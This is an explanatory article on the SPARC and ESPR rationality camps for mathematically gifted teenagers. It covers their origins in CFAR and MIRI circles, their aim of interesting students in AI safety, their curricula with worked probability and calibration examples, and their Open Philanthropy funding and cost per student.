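# Summer Camps for Mathematically Gifted Teenagers as a Source of AI Safety Researchers

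## What are SPARC and ESPR, and why were they founded?

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) and the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) are free residential summer camps for teenagers who are exceptionally good at mathematics. SPARC meets in the San Francisco Bay Area and first ran in 2012. ESPR meets in England and began in 2016 as a European version of SPARC. Students at both do some mathematics and computer science, but the camps are named for applied rationality, or techniques for forming accurate beliefs and acting on one's goals. SPARC's founders were AI researchers and advocates of AI safety, the field that works on preventing harm from AI. Some hoped a few of the students would one day work in that field.

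### The two camps

SPARC takes about 30 students for ten days, according to *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 (SPARC)*, its organisers' appeal for donations on Manifund, a website that raises money for charitable projects. The students are of high-school age, roughly 14 to 18. The first camp lasted a week. When Davey (2018) interviewed the camp's director, Yan Zhang, for *Teaching Today’s AI Students To Be Tomorrow’s Ethical Leaders*, it lasted two weeks and took 30 to 35 students. The organisers scheduled the 2026 camp for 22 July to 1 August at California State University, East Bay.

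ESPR accepts students aged 16 to 19 from any country. Its *FAQ* describes a ten-day program with around 30 students and a dozen staff, in a sixteenth-century country house in Somerset. The organisers scheduled the 2026 camp for 26 July to 5 August, which overlapped with SPARC. FABRIC, the Prague nonprofit that now runs ESPR, also runs the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR), a more technical camp for students up to 21.

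Teaching, meals and lodging are free at both camps, and both offer help with travel. SPARC's organisers put their costs at $100,000 to $150,000 a year, or about $450 per student per day at the upper end.

Both camps draw students from mathematical competitions, above all the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest to which each country sends a team of up to six school students. Davey wrote that most SPARC students had won olympiads in mathematics or computing, while the organisers' 2026 appeal mentions three who had been to the IMO. Both can be true, since most olympiad winners win national contests and never reach the IMO.

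Chen, who attended SPARC in 2013 and 2014, wrote in *Things SPARC* that the instructors wanted to teach things students could use in life, although the programme looked like a maths camp on paper. Alongside probability theory, he had classes on posture and on getting over his reluctance to do things like exercise.

### The ideas and organisations behind them

The founders' reasons for running such a camp make little sense without some vocabulary from the circles they moved in.

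An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers consider advanced AI one of the gravest, largely because nobody has a dependable way to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, which is known as the problem of AI alignment. A very capable system could still pursue the wrong goal, and a capable enough one might be hard to stop.

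The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began working on this danger years before most AI researchers paid attention to it. In 2012 it was still called the Singularity Institute, and its staff used the term "Friendly AI" for what people now call alignment. They thought the problem would require new mathematics, so they looked for mathematicians.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which grew out of MIRI, is a nonprofit that runs workshops, mostly for adults, on avoiding cognitive biases (systematic errors in human judgement) and improving mental habits and decisions. Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes a 2016 *New York Times* article by Jennifer Kahn on its origin. According to Kahn, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often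 dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to find a way round this problem. Teaching rationality and worrying about AI were therefore connected before any camp existed, though CFAR's workshops covered much else.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. Its members choose charities and careers on that basis, and many have concluded that reducing existential risk, including the risk from AI, is one of the best uses of their money or careers.

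### How SPARC began

Davey credits five people with creating SPARC. Paul Christiano was a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley and a research associate of the Singularity Institute. Jacob Steinhardt was studying for a doctorate in AI at Stanford, and Yan Zhang for one in mathematics at MIT. Andrew Critch and Salamon were cofounders of CFAR. Salamon was its executive director, and Critch later became a research fellow at MIRI. According to Critch's *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*, Christiano, Steinhardt and Zhang were IMO alumni, so they had come up through the same contests as the students they wanted to recruit.

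The list of five founders probably simplifies what happened slightly. Critch's page, written between the first and second camps, lists Christiano, Steinhardt and CFAR as the organisers. It lists Critch himself and Zhang among the "other instructors", along with Nisan Stiennon, a Stanford mathematics student whom Davey leaves out. By May 2016 the five were running the camp, and Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* lists exactly those names. (Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the camps' main funder on public record from 2016 to 2022.) The five may therefore be called founders partly because they stayed.

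MIRI's staff were more involved in starting the camp than the list suggests. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012) says that several of them were developing it with Christiano and a few others. The report calls the camp "a major step forward in our efforts to locate elite young math talent" who might be useful in MIRI's research, and links it to the new organisation that was about to become CFAR.

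Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, explained its interest in young people two months later in *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, part of a series of posts on how to buy reductions in AI risk. He argued that young people are more open to radical ideas such as AI risk, have not yet settled into careers and status games, and are better at inventing new mathematics. Commenters disputed the last claim, citing research on the ages at which mathematicians do their best work. SPARC was first on Muehlhauser's list of projects, at a cost of roughly $30,000. He added that it would have no classes on existential risk but would draw young talent towards "efficient altruism in general". When a commenter asked why the institute did not leave the job to established maths camps such as Ross and PROMYS, the reply from the institute's side was that those camps taught different things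 and did not put students in contact with "us".

That is a very plain statement of recruiting intent from the head of a sponsoring organisation. It is weaker evidence of the motives of the instructors, who designed the classes and had their own reasons.

SPARC first ran in August 2012, though sources conflict on the year. Davey gives 2012, but Open Philanthropy's staff wrote in May 2016 that SPARC had "existed for three years", which points to 2013. Contemporary records confirm the earlier date. Richard Rusczyk, who founded the maths education company Art of Problem Solving, announced in April 2012 that the camp would meet at UC Berkeley from 6 to 13 August, as Rice and Naik document. The institute's staff reported in MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that they had co-sponsored a week-long SPARC there in early August. Critch called SPARC 2012 "the first running of the camp".

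Open Philanthropy's figure may come from counting CFAR's years of involvement. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, which explains another grant from the same summer, that CFAR "has helped run" SPARC for three years, and CFAR was still being formed in August 2012. The date does not depend on this guess.

### From EuroSPARC to ESPR

Four years later CFAR scheduled a similar camp in Europe, EuroSPARC, for 19 to 26 July 2016 in Oxford. It was open to mathematically talented students from any country who were 19 or younger and had not yet started university. CFAR planned for roughly 20 students and 10 instructors. Open Philanthropy paid for it, and its staff thought the camp would probably not have happened that year without the funding.

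In 2017 the organisers renamed the camp ESPR, moved it to London in August and extended it to two weeks. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality European Summer Program on Rationality* gives an expected enrolment of about 40 students aged 16 to 19, double the number planned for Oxford. Owen Shen, who had attended EuroSPARC as a student, returned to help with admissions and work as a counsellor. His account of that summer, *Unofficial ESPR Post-mortem*, describes frankly how the organisers thought about their aims. In 2019 CFAR handed ESPR over to a separate European organisation under Jan Kulveit, from which FABRIC later emerged.

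### What the camps were for

The organisers have described the purpose of the camps many times, and the descriptions vary with the reader they had in mind.

Critch's notes for fellow instructors list three teaching objectives, carried over from 2012. Students should learn mathematical tools for thinking about large-scale decisions, such as how risky a public policy is or how efficient a charity is. They should learn to notice cognitive biases in themselves and others. They should also practise productivity and social skills so they can fit into teams working on important problems. The only AI content is basic machine learning, taught as one of the tools.

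A few years later, Critch wrote to potential donors in *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) Fundraising* that mathematically talented young people often fail to apply their analytical skills to their own lives or to the world. He thought this mattered because people tend to feel much the same about a harm to thousands as about a harm to millions, so reasoning well about global problems takes deliberate analysis. He argued that the world therefore needs its best analysts to care about such problems, and gave AI safety as an example. By this reasoning, the camp would be worth running even if no student ever went into AI.

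The 2015 proposal to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, is much more specific. Steinhardt was the lead applicant, and FLI's *Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition* (2023) reproduces the abstract. According to the abstract, AI's effect on society depends on what sort of people build it as well as on the technology, so the next generation of AI researchers should include thoughtful, safety-conscious people, and a camp for IMO-level students is a way to reach them early. The program would emphasise AI, correcting cognitive biases and choosing a high-impact career, "including AI safety research as a primary consideration". Many classes would cover AI and related technical subjects, and two would cover AI's effects on society.

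Applicants to an AI safety research fund have a strong incentive to stress AI safety, so the abstract probably overstates how central the subject was to daily life at the camp. Still, in it one of the two main organisers committed to presenting AI safety careers to high-school students.

A year later, Open Philanthropy's staff said they were "especially interested" in the possibility that SPARC would make students more aware of effective altruism (EA) and of potential risks from advanced AI. Zhang described the camp's aims more loosely to Davey in 2018. He said the instructors had many conversations about EA with students, "but we don't push the students to become EA", and that the official aim was to produce future leaders in any field, from medicine to law. Davey was writing for FLI, which had funded the camp, so he was unlikely to press Zhang on this.

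The camps' publicity for teenagers and parents has mostly been more general. SPARC's home page offers talented high schoolers the chance "to develop quantitative skills and apply them to the world", with no mention of AI or EA. In their 2026 appeal to donors, by contrast, the organisers promise AI literacy with a leaning towards safety, and AI safety classes taught by people who have worked at AI safety training programs. ESPR's publicity has been somewhat more open about AI. An early announcement, which a blog reprinted as *European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)* (2017), lists AI among the subjects and gives the ultimate goal as showing how quantitative skills apply outside the classroom. A later call for applicants, *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo, apply by June 12th*, includes AI safety in the curriculum and says the team aim to run camps they would have enjoyed as teenagers.

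Davey describes ESPR as "explicitly focused on AI risk", but Shen's account makes that hard to accept for 2017. Shen wanted the camp to produce people motivated to work on rationality and effective altruism. Other staff resisted, because they wanted a more playful camp where students could explore many ideas without having any pushed on them. The published mission statement was vague enough for everyone to support, so the staff ended up arguing about the camp's values during the camp. Shen came to accept much of the criticism, and by the end he wanted ESPR to get more people thinking altruistically, with effectiveness and rationality as "merely nice-to-haves".

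Some years after SPARC began, an alumnus urging other teenagers to apply wrote that people around CFAR had started it to get maths students interested in AI alignment and EA, and that its focus had since widened. The alumnus had attended only the summer before and was presumably repeating what others had said. The 2012 documents largely support the claim about motive, at least for MIRI's leadership, who wanted mathematicians for their research and expected the camp to draw students towards EA-style altruism. But the classes seem to have moved towards AI safety over time. Muehlhauser ruled out classes on existential risk for the first summer, whereas Davey counts more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk across 2016 and 2017, several of them purely technical. Chen, a counsellor in 2015, added a note to his own description in 2018 warning readers that SPARC had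 "changed direction substantially" since then, but he did not say in which direction.

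## Who gets in, and what are they taught?

### Admissions

For the first SPARC camp, in 2012, the organisers mailed invitations to the teenagers they wanted, which brought in as much top young talent as the camp could hold, according to a comment by one of them on *Reaching young math/compsci talent*. They probably found the names in contest rankings, since Critch described SPARC some months later as a camp for students with top national rankings in mathematics competitions.

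Christiano (2017) gave the reasoning behind this in *SPARC*, a short set of slides about the camp. He claimed that the organisers could pick out high-school students with "a significant probability of becoming top researchers". Olympiad results are an obvious way to find such students, because few other public measures of mathematical ability exist for sixteen-year-olds. They are imperfect because contests reward quick ingenuity on problems that somebody has already solved, while research often means months on a problem that may have no solution.

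Students now apply to SPARC, and the application does not emphasise contest results. According to Borderless' *SPARC*, a summary on a website that lists student programmes, applicants to the 2026 camp submitted a written application by 24 January, and staff interviewed some of them briefly. SPARC required no grades, test scores or recommendation letters. It invited applicants to mention any accomplishments, projects or awards they were proud of, so they could list an olympiad medal, a piece of software or a novel. The staff have historically looked for people who are curious and driven to find answers, or self-reflective, or good at simplifying hard problems. Anyone still in high school or in the first year of university could apply, though SPARC generally takes students from the 11th grade (age 16 or 17) upwards.

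According to Davey, most of the students in 2018 were still olympiad winners. The selectors may have given weight to contest results, or word of a free camp may have spread fastest among people who already met at olympiad training. The public descriptions don't show which.

ESPR has a longer process, which it shares with PAIR, FABRIC's camp on AI. FABRIC's *Application process 2026* sets out three stages:

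1. Applicants complete a form with a task and a few open-ended questions, on which FABRIC advises them to spend no more than two hours.
2. FABRIC invites a fraction of them to do a couple of further tasks, which take about two hours in total.
3. Those who do well have an online interview about themselves, their interests and the camp.

For 2026, the application form was due on 12 January, and FABRIC expected to make final decisions by 9 March. Applicants could use a language model if they named it and explained how they had used it, but the organisers doubted that its answers would be interesting and preferred applicants to write in their own voice. They also warned that admission standards were somewhat higher than in earlier years.

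ESPR's organisers recruit slightly beyond mathematics. They asked for "exceptionally strong reasoning skills" in the 2017 announcement, *European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)*, and according to the current FAQ they welcome people who are passionate about philosophy, economics or history. The camp's home page still describes its students as mathematically talented.

As an experiment, SPARC's staff admitted some excellent writers and original thinkers alongside the olympiad students. Zhang told Davey that the writers and original thinkers had consistently done well because they brought something that "the Math Olympiad kids don't have". He gave no numbers, and he was judging his own experiment. But his explanation fits his view that mathematical teenagers lack practice at dealing with other people and arguing productively.

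### A day at camp

Christiano's slides describe a 12-day camp with 30 hours of class, plus labs and a lot of discussion. He sorted the topics into mathematics and computer science, "decision-making and being a human", and the world outside. He argued that the students were already very good at quantitative thinking, so the camp should get them to think as rigorously about a much broader range of things. He thought this might give many of them a head start of several years. Zhang made a similar point, that the most useful next thing for a student who has already won olympiads to learn is usually not more mathematics.

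SPARC's *Student life* gives a recent timetable. Students have three seminars in the morning, each about an hour long, then electives, activities and free time in the afternoon and a visiting speaker in the evening. They learn in groups of six to eight, mostly through discussion, and have two rest days for outings and activities that students or staff organise. The sample classes include:

- "Noticing", a mindfulness practice in paying attention to what one usually ignores.
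- "Cognitive biases", on techniques to counter them. The description adds, candidly, that students "will never truly overcome" bias.
- "Superforecasting", on making predictions with probabilities attached.
- "Statistical street fighting", on using basic arithmetic to catch dubious claims.

Students also practise estimation in a contest called the Fermithon, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for rough calculations from very little data. They break an unknown quantity into parts they can guess. To estimate how many school buses California has, for instance, a student might guess the number of pupils, the share who ride a bus and the number of children each bus carries.

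The social side of the curriculum is unusual for a maths camp. Zhang taught classes on social skills and on signalling (what people's behaviour conveys about them), and sometimes led improvisation games. There has also been a negotiation workshop. Chen, who attended in 2013 and 2014, learned to climb trees in a class on expanding one's comfort zone. He wrote that the social skills stuck with others but never with him, and he thought each student took away whatever mattered most to them.

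In 2017 SPARC made half its classes optional at the suggestion of Ofer Grossman, a former student who had joined the staff. The classes stayed full. Zhang and the other founders had come to think that conversations after class often helped students more than the classes did, so they built one-to-one time and group discussions into the schedule. Guests came from OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, Dropbox and Quora. Albert Ni, a Dropbox engineer, spoke about mistakes that mathematical people commonly make later in life.

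On the example day that ESPR publishes, the classes are optional and share the schedule with activities that run until midnight. One class, "What's stopping you", is about why talented people rarely set ambitious goals and carry them out. "Defense against the dark arts" is about noticing when someone uses rhetoric in place of reasons, with car salesmen as the example. On a "Boggle walk", students look around for things they cannot explain, such as a patch of discoloured wall. Later, students lead sessions on anything from swing dancing to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, and on the final day they control the agenda. Alumni consistently tell the organisers that the point is the other students and the atmosphere, not the classes.

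### A Bayesian update and a calibration exercise

Some of the techniques are mathematically exact. The example day at ESPR begins with a class on Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. One of its applications is working out how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease actually has it.

Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 5% of people without the disease. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive. Of the other 9,900, another 495 test positive. Only 90 of the 585 positive results are correct, so a person who tests positive has about a 15% chance of being ill, not the 90% that people guess when they forget how rare the disease is.

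A quicker method uses odds. Before the test, the odds of illness are 1 to 99. A positive result is 18 times as likely for a sick person as for a healthy one (90% divided by 5%), so the student multiplies the odds by 18 and gets 18 to 99, which is again about 15%. If a second, independent test is also positive, the student multiplies by 18 again and gets 324 to 99, or about 77%.

Students can also use the multiplier outside medicine. A student whose friend hasn't answered a message can ask how much more likely silence would be if the friend were angry than if the friend were busy. If silence is about equally likely either way, it is little evidence that the friend is angry rather than busy.

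Calibration means matching confidence to accuracy. A calibrated person is right about 90% of the times they say they are 90% sure. Chen said he learned at SPARC to tell being 90% confident from being 70% confident. A simple exercise is to answer 20 factual questions with ranges, each wide enough that the student is 90% sure it contains the true figure. A calibrated student's ranges should contain about 18 of the 20 true figures. A student whose ranges contain only 14 is almost certainly overconfident, because a calibrated person would do that badly only about 1% of the time.

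The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, shows how much the overconfidence hurt the student's accuracy. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Our student said 90% and was right 70% of the time, which gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Saying 70% each time would have scored 0.21. Saying 50% every time, which takes no knowledge, would have scored the same 0.25, so the overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of what the student knew.

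### How much of it was about AI risk?

Of SPARC's ten or more classes on AI and existential risk in 2016 and 2017, Davey names six:

| Class | Teacher |
|---|---|
| "Machine Learning" | Jacob Steinhardt |
| "Tensorflow" | Jacob Steinhardt |
| "Optimization" | John Schulman |
| "Irresponsible Futurism" | Paul Christiano |
| "Effective Do-Gooding" | Paul Christiano |
| "Long-Term Thinking on AI and Automization" | Michael Webb |

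Schulman cofounded OpenAI, and TensorFlow is Google's software library for building neural networks. *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt* (Kumar, 2016), a page about the FLI grant, lists one more, "Inference in graphical models". Graphical models are diagrams that show which uncertain quantities depend directly on which others, and inference in them amounts to applying Bayes' theorem to many quantities at once.

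If there were 11 such classes over the two summers, a student could attend five or six each year. Out of Christiano's 30 hours of class time, that is roughly 18% if each class lasted an hour and 28% if each lasted an hour and a half. These figures are upper limits for most students, since half the classes in 2017 were optional.

Much of that time had little to do with risk. A university student would meet machine learning, TensorFlow and optimisation in an introductory course, and "Effective Do-Gooding" was presumably about effective altruism. Judging by titles alone, only "Irresponsible Futurism" and Webb's class dealt with where AI might lead. Steinhardt's proposal to FLI had promised two classes a summer on AI's effects on society. Assuming hour-long classes, that would be about 7% of 30 hours. Even if every class that Davey leaves unnamed was about AI risk, the share would be only about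 12%.

AI risk probably took up a tenth of the teaching or less. It was also fairly new. In slides from around January 2017, Christiano mentioned explicit discussion of AI's impacts and ethics as something added "this year". But class hours are a poor measure of influence at a camp whose founders thought the conversations mattered more. A student curious about AI risk could spend an evening asking Christiano or Steinhardt about it.

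### The 2026 curricula

In their appeal on Manifund, SPARC's organisers now list safety-oriented AI literacy as its own subject, alongside estimation, causal inference (working out what causes what from data) and agency. The AI safety teachers have worked at MATS, which pairs aspiring researchers with mentors, or at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. A former trader at the firm Jane Street teaches a class on markets, and there are technical classes on type theory, topology and statistics. The organisers say that some students arrive already interested in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing internally.

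In 2016 and 2017 AI researchers mostly taught students how the technology worked. By 2026 AI safety was a field with its own training programmes, and SPARC could hire teachers from them. The content seems to have changed, but the organisers, who were writing for donors, give no hours for 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether the subject's share of class time grew. None of the four sample classes on SPARC's page for prospective students is about AI.

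ESPR's case is less clear, because its organisers have described the curriculum in nearly the same sentence for years but keep changing the item about AI. The 2017 announcement listed "artificial intelligence". By 2021 the item was "AI safety" (ESPR, 2021), as it was in the 2022 call, *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo*. ESPR's 2026 home page lists "AI evaluation", while the organisers' post *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026* lists only "AI". Evaluation means testing what AI systems can do and how they behave. Much of it serves safety, since a developer needs to know whether a model is dangerous before releasing it, but a class could equally be about measuring how good a model is at mathematics. The example day contains no AI class.

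PAIR may explain some of this. Its students learn how current AI systems work, study mathematical theories of the human mind and ask how the two relate. Nobody can attend both camps in one summer, so a seventeen-year-old whose main interest is AI will probably choose PAIR. ESPR can then spend its time on other things. The themes that the organisers say students appreciate at both camps are personal, such as "Why do you believe what you believe, and when did it start?"

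### Can teenagers learn this?

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from ordinary schools in Spain, where Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024) tested a workshop against causal illusions, beliefs that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated. As they report in *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, they piloted the workshop with 287 students, then ran it with 1,668 in 40 schools.

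Matute told the Royal Society that the workshop started by fooling the students. The researchers showed them a supposedly hi-tech ring, said it would improve their physical and mental abilities, and asked them to test it. The students' tests had no control condition, or a flawed one. The researchers then explained what had gone wrong and taught them about control conditions and confounding variables (other factors that might produce the same result). A control group attended a workshop of the same length on nanotechnology.

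Afterwards all the students did an online task in which they could give a fictitious drug to fictitious patients, one at a time, and see who recovered. The drug did nothing, but most patients recovered anyway. A student who gives the drug to nearly everybody sees many recoveries and has almost no untreated patients to compare them with. The control group gave the drug often and came to believe it worked. Students from the ring workshop gave it less often, so they could see that untreated patients recovered too, and they judged the drug more accurately.

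Six months later the researchers tested 353 students, this time with a story about aliens and mutants and a new control group. The students who had taken the workshop still did better. Martínez and colleagues call the effects medium to large and long-lasting.

This is good evidence that teenagers can learn to avoid a particular error and still avoid it half a year later. The Spanish workshop covered only that error, and the test afterwards called for the same remedy as the lesson. SPARC and ESPR teach dozens of techniques in the hope that students will use them to choose careers and form opinions about the world, which are much less similar to what they practice in class. Their students are also a few dozen volunteers whom the staff chose for their curiosity and ability. They may learn faster than a typical class, but many of them probably already know what a control group is, and so have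 less to gain.

The camps' public evidence is also weaker, and most of it is testimony. Chen estimated that about a quarter of the life skills he regularly used came from SPARC, but he had no way to know which of them he would have learned anyway.

Teaching about AI risk is harder to test than any of this. The researchers in Spain knew that the drug did nothing, and a calibration exercise has an answer key. A discussion of whether advanced AI might cause a catastrophe has no known answer to check against, so a student who leaves more worried may have learned to reason better or may only have absorbed the instructor's opinion.

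## How were the camps tied to CFAR and MIRI, and who paid for them?

CFAR was SPARC's legal home for roughly its first ten years and ran the European camp until 2019. MIRI helped set up the first SPARC in 2012, but after that it was connected to the camps mostly through people who worked for both. Most of the money on public record came from Open Philanthropy, whose staff hoped the camps would interest gifted students in effective altruism and AI risk.

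### CFAR's legal role

SPARC had no full-time staff in its early years, and becoming a charity would have required a board, accounts and tax filings. The organisers instead used fiscal sponsorship, an American arrangement in which an existing charity accepts donations for a project and does its paperwork. CFAR's *Sponsored Projects* lists SPARC alongside Lightcone Infrastructure, which supports research on rationality and AI. Foundations that wanted to support SPARC therefore made grants to CFAR for that purpose.

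CFAR was more involved in SPARC's daily business than some fiscal sponsors are in their projects. In 2016 it planned to hire and manage one person who would split their time evenly between CFAR's operations and SPARC's logistics. According to Open Philanthropy, each half of the position would cost $47,500 a year in salary and benefits, and separate grants would pay for the two halves.

The European camp belonged to CFAR, which ran EuroSPARC as a pilot in 2016. A year later, Open Philanthropy described ESPR as CFAR's own program. ESPR's staff would have to leave CFAR to become independent, while SPARC's organisers already ran their own camp and mainly needed a legal body to hold the money.

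### The people they shared

Three of the five people who ran SPARC in May 2016 had positions at CFAR. Salamon led CFAR, and Critch and Zhang were curriculum consultants there. Critch also worked at MIRI, and Zhang also taught mathematics at Berkeley. The other two, Christiano and Steinhardt, had no position at CFAR.

Salamon was the only one of the five whose salary covered any work on SPARC, but Open Philanthropy's staff understood that she spent little more time on the camp than the four volunteers. CFAR had little power to direct unpaid instructors with careers elsewhere. Its influence on what students heard probably came from the instructors' own views, which they would have held whichever charity managed the camp's finances.

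### What MIRI did

MIRI was most involved in 2012, when its staff helped develop SPARC and it co-sponsored the first camp with CFAR. But the two organisations were barely separate that summer. According to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, CFAR's founders incorporated it in 2011 as the Feynman Foundation and gave it its present name on 10 July 2012, less than four weeks before SPARC opened.

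By then MIRI's leaders were already treating the camp as CFAR's. MIRI's *Summer Challenge* (2012), an appeal to donors that July, lists SPARC among the things CFAR would do with its money. Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, wrote about the same appeal in *SI’s Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012). He wanted CFAR to take over MIRI's work on rationality so that MIRI could concentrate on research. He still expected some benefit from SPARC, writing that even without classes on existential risk, some students "might end up being interested in FAI stuff by osmosis" (FAI is Friendly AI). One donor, who had just given $6,000 to CFAR, commented that CFAR could help MIRI in return by recruiting top talent for a Friendly AI team.

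Christiano described the benefits differently after the first camp. He told MIRI's newsletter that roughly half the teaching had covered the foundations of probabilistic reasoning and half had covered rationality in the style of LessWrong, the web forum where many of MIRI's supporters met. He thought SPARC would help CFAR learn how to reach a wider audience and gain a good reputation. He did not mention recruits for MIRI in the part the newsletter quoted.

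MIRI's formal role seems to have ended there. Critch did not list it among the organisers of the 2013 camp, and he asked readers for funding ideas. Three years later, Open Philanthropy's staff reviewed SPARC's organisers and sources of income and mentioned MIRI only as Critch's employer. MIRI was therefore involved in SPARC, but SPARC was not a MIRI camp.

MIRI did recruit researchers through the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which it ran with CFAR from 2015. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program Applications Open* describes the fifth program as 16 days of CFAR's rationality material, MIRI's view of the alignment problem and several days of research alongside MIRI staff, for mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers who seriously want to make technical progress on AI alignment. SPARC did not ask students to commit to working on alignment, and its timetable included no research with MIRI.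 In 2018 CFAR and MIRI added a series of workshops on AI risk for computer scientists. By then MIRI could recruit adults directly, and had less need to wait for teenagers to become old enough to work as researchers.

### The grants

The first large outside grant came from FLI, which recommended $88,050 for SPARC in 2015. It covered three years at about $30,000 a year, a third of SPARC's 2015 budget of roughly $90,000. Davey reports that FLI's money for this round of grants came from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, so Open Philanthropy was indirectly funding SPARC a year before it made its own grant.

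| Year | Funder | Recipient | For | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | FLI | Steinhardt | SPARC, three years | $88,050 |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | CFAR | SPARC, two years | $304,000 |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | CFAR | EuroSPARC | $120,000 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | CFAR | ESPR, two years | $340,000 |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | CFAR | SPARC, two years | $560,000 |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | ESPR | General support, two years | $510,000 |
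| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | CFAR | SPARC, two years | $700,000 |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | SPARC | General support | $180,000 |

The $120,000 for EuroSPARC was part of a $1,035,000 grant to CFAR. Open Philanthropy also recommended two grants to FABRIC, the Prague nonprofit that grew out of ESPR. One was $500,000 over two years for free camps (*FABRIC Rationality Camp Programs*), and the other was $1,436,000 over two years for general support (*FABRIC General Support*).

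Open Philanthropy's grants for the camps total $4.65 million, with about $1.74 million for SPARC and $2.91 million for the European camps and their offshoots. The total excludes about $2.3 million in general support for CFAR between 2016 and 2020, some of which must have helped the camps indirectly. Steinhardt also raised money from companies, and in 2016 SPARC expected low tens of thousands of dollars a year from them.

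The grant of $137,000 for 2016 alone was one and a half times SPARC's entire 2015 budget. Open Philanthropy's staff wanted SPARC to have a logistics manager, travel money, events for former students and some savings, since it had no reserves. They also wanted to free up the organisers' time, because they thought several organisers did important work elsewhere. Christiano and Steinhardt were both AI researchers who cared about safety, so the grant would have some benefit even if no student changed their plans.

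### What the funders hoped for, and what worried them

In 2016, Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that SPARC's impact was hard to assess because the camp was young and its students were still in high school. They relied instead on their high opinion of several instructors, conversations with people who knew the camp, and the students' evident talent. They concluded that a stronger SPARC could draw some of the country's best young mathematicians towards effective altruism, and so towards the causes that Open Philanthropy tends to fund.

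Open Philanthropy's staff explained later grants more briefly, and their hopes for the camps varied. In 2017 they expected ESPR to orient students towards problems that Open Philanthropy considered high-impact. When they renewed SPARC's grant in 2018, they repeated their interest in awareness of effective altruism and of issues important to its community, but no longer mentioned AI. By 2022 they had a more ambitious aim than awareness, and believed that SPARC could encourage students to work on projects related to effective altruism and the reduction of global catastrophic risk. All the grants for which they named a category came under work on global catastrophic risks, so it is fair to say that the main funder saw the camps as a way to bring people into that work, though the instructors may also have had other aims.

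Open Philanthropy, however, did not particularly want the camps to supply MIRI with researchers. In the summer of 2016, its staff wrote that CFAR's fellows program appeared to have successfully recruited researchers for MIRI. They had at first guessed that this might be quite valuable. After evaluating MIRI's research, they lowered their estimate substantially but were still very unsure.

Open Philanthropy's main worry about the SPARC grant was that CFAR would manage the new logistics employee, because it had "some reservations about CFAR's management capabilities". Two months later, explaining the larger grant, Open Philanthropy wrote more strongly that CFAR's management and operations fell below what it normally expected of grantees, and that CFAR had made only limited improvements in two years. It funded CFAR anyway because it shared CFAR's goals, thought CFAR had already drawn talented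 people into work on AI risk, and hoped money would help CFAR fix its weaknesses. By January 2018, Open Philanthropy judged that CFAR had largely met its milestones for improvement (*Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)*).

The funder asked CFAR for much better evidence about adults than about teenagers. Staff wanted CFAR to document how many people had changed their career plans because of its workshops, and in 2018 they said they would judge its performance on that year's grant mainly by evidence of improved careers. For SPARC, their published follow-up questions were about the logistics manager, the time saved and the corporate fundraising. For EuroSPARC, they asked whether the students were good and enjoyed the camp, and whether the instructors thought it had gone well. Nobody publicly asked what the students went on to do. It would have been too early to ask in 2016,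 but not six years and well over a million dollars later. Requiring a survey of each year's students at, say, 22 and 25 would have cost little and produced much of the evidence that is now missing.

### What it cost per student

SPARC spent about $90,000 in 2015. The number of students that year is uncertain, but Davey reported 30 to 35 per summer in 2018. If the 2015 camp was the same size, it cost about $2,600 to $3,000 per student. This estimate treats the whole budget as camp spending and the instructors' time as free.

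If SPARC spent the $700,000 from the 2022 grant evenly over two summers, had no other income and taught 30 to 35 students each summer, each place cost between $10,000 and $11,700, about four times the 2015 figure.

The same method works for other years:

| Basis | Money per year | Students | Per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC budget, 2015 | $90,000 | 30–35 | $2,600–3,000 |
| EuroSPARC grant, 2016 | $120,000 | 20 | $6,000 |
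| ESPR grant, 2017 | $170,000 | 40 | $4,250 |
| SPARC grant, 2018 | $280,000 | 30–35 | $8,000–9,300 |
| SPARC grant, 2022 | $350,000 | 30–35 | $10,000–11,700 |
| SPARC organisers' estimate, 2026 | $100,000–150,000 | 30 | $3,300–5,000 |

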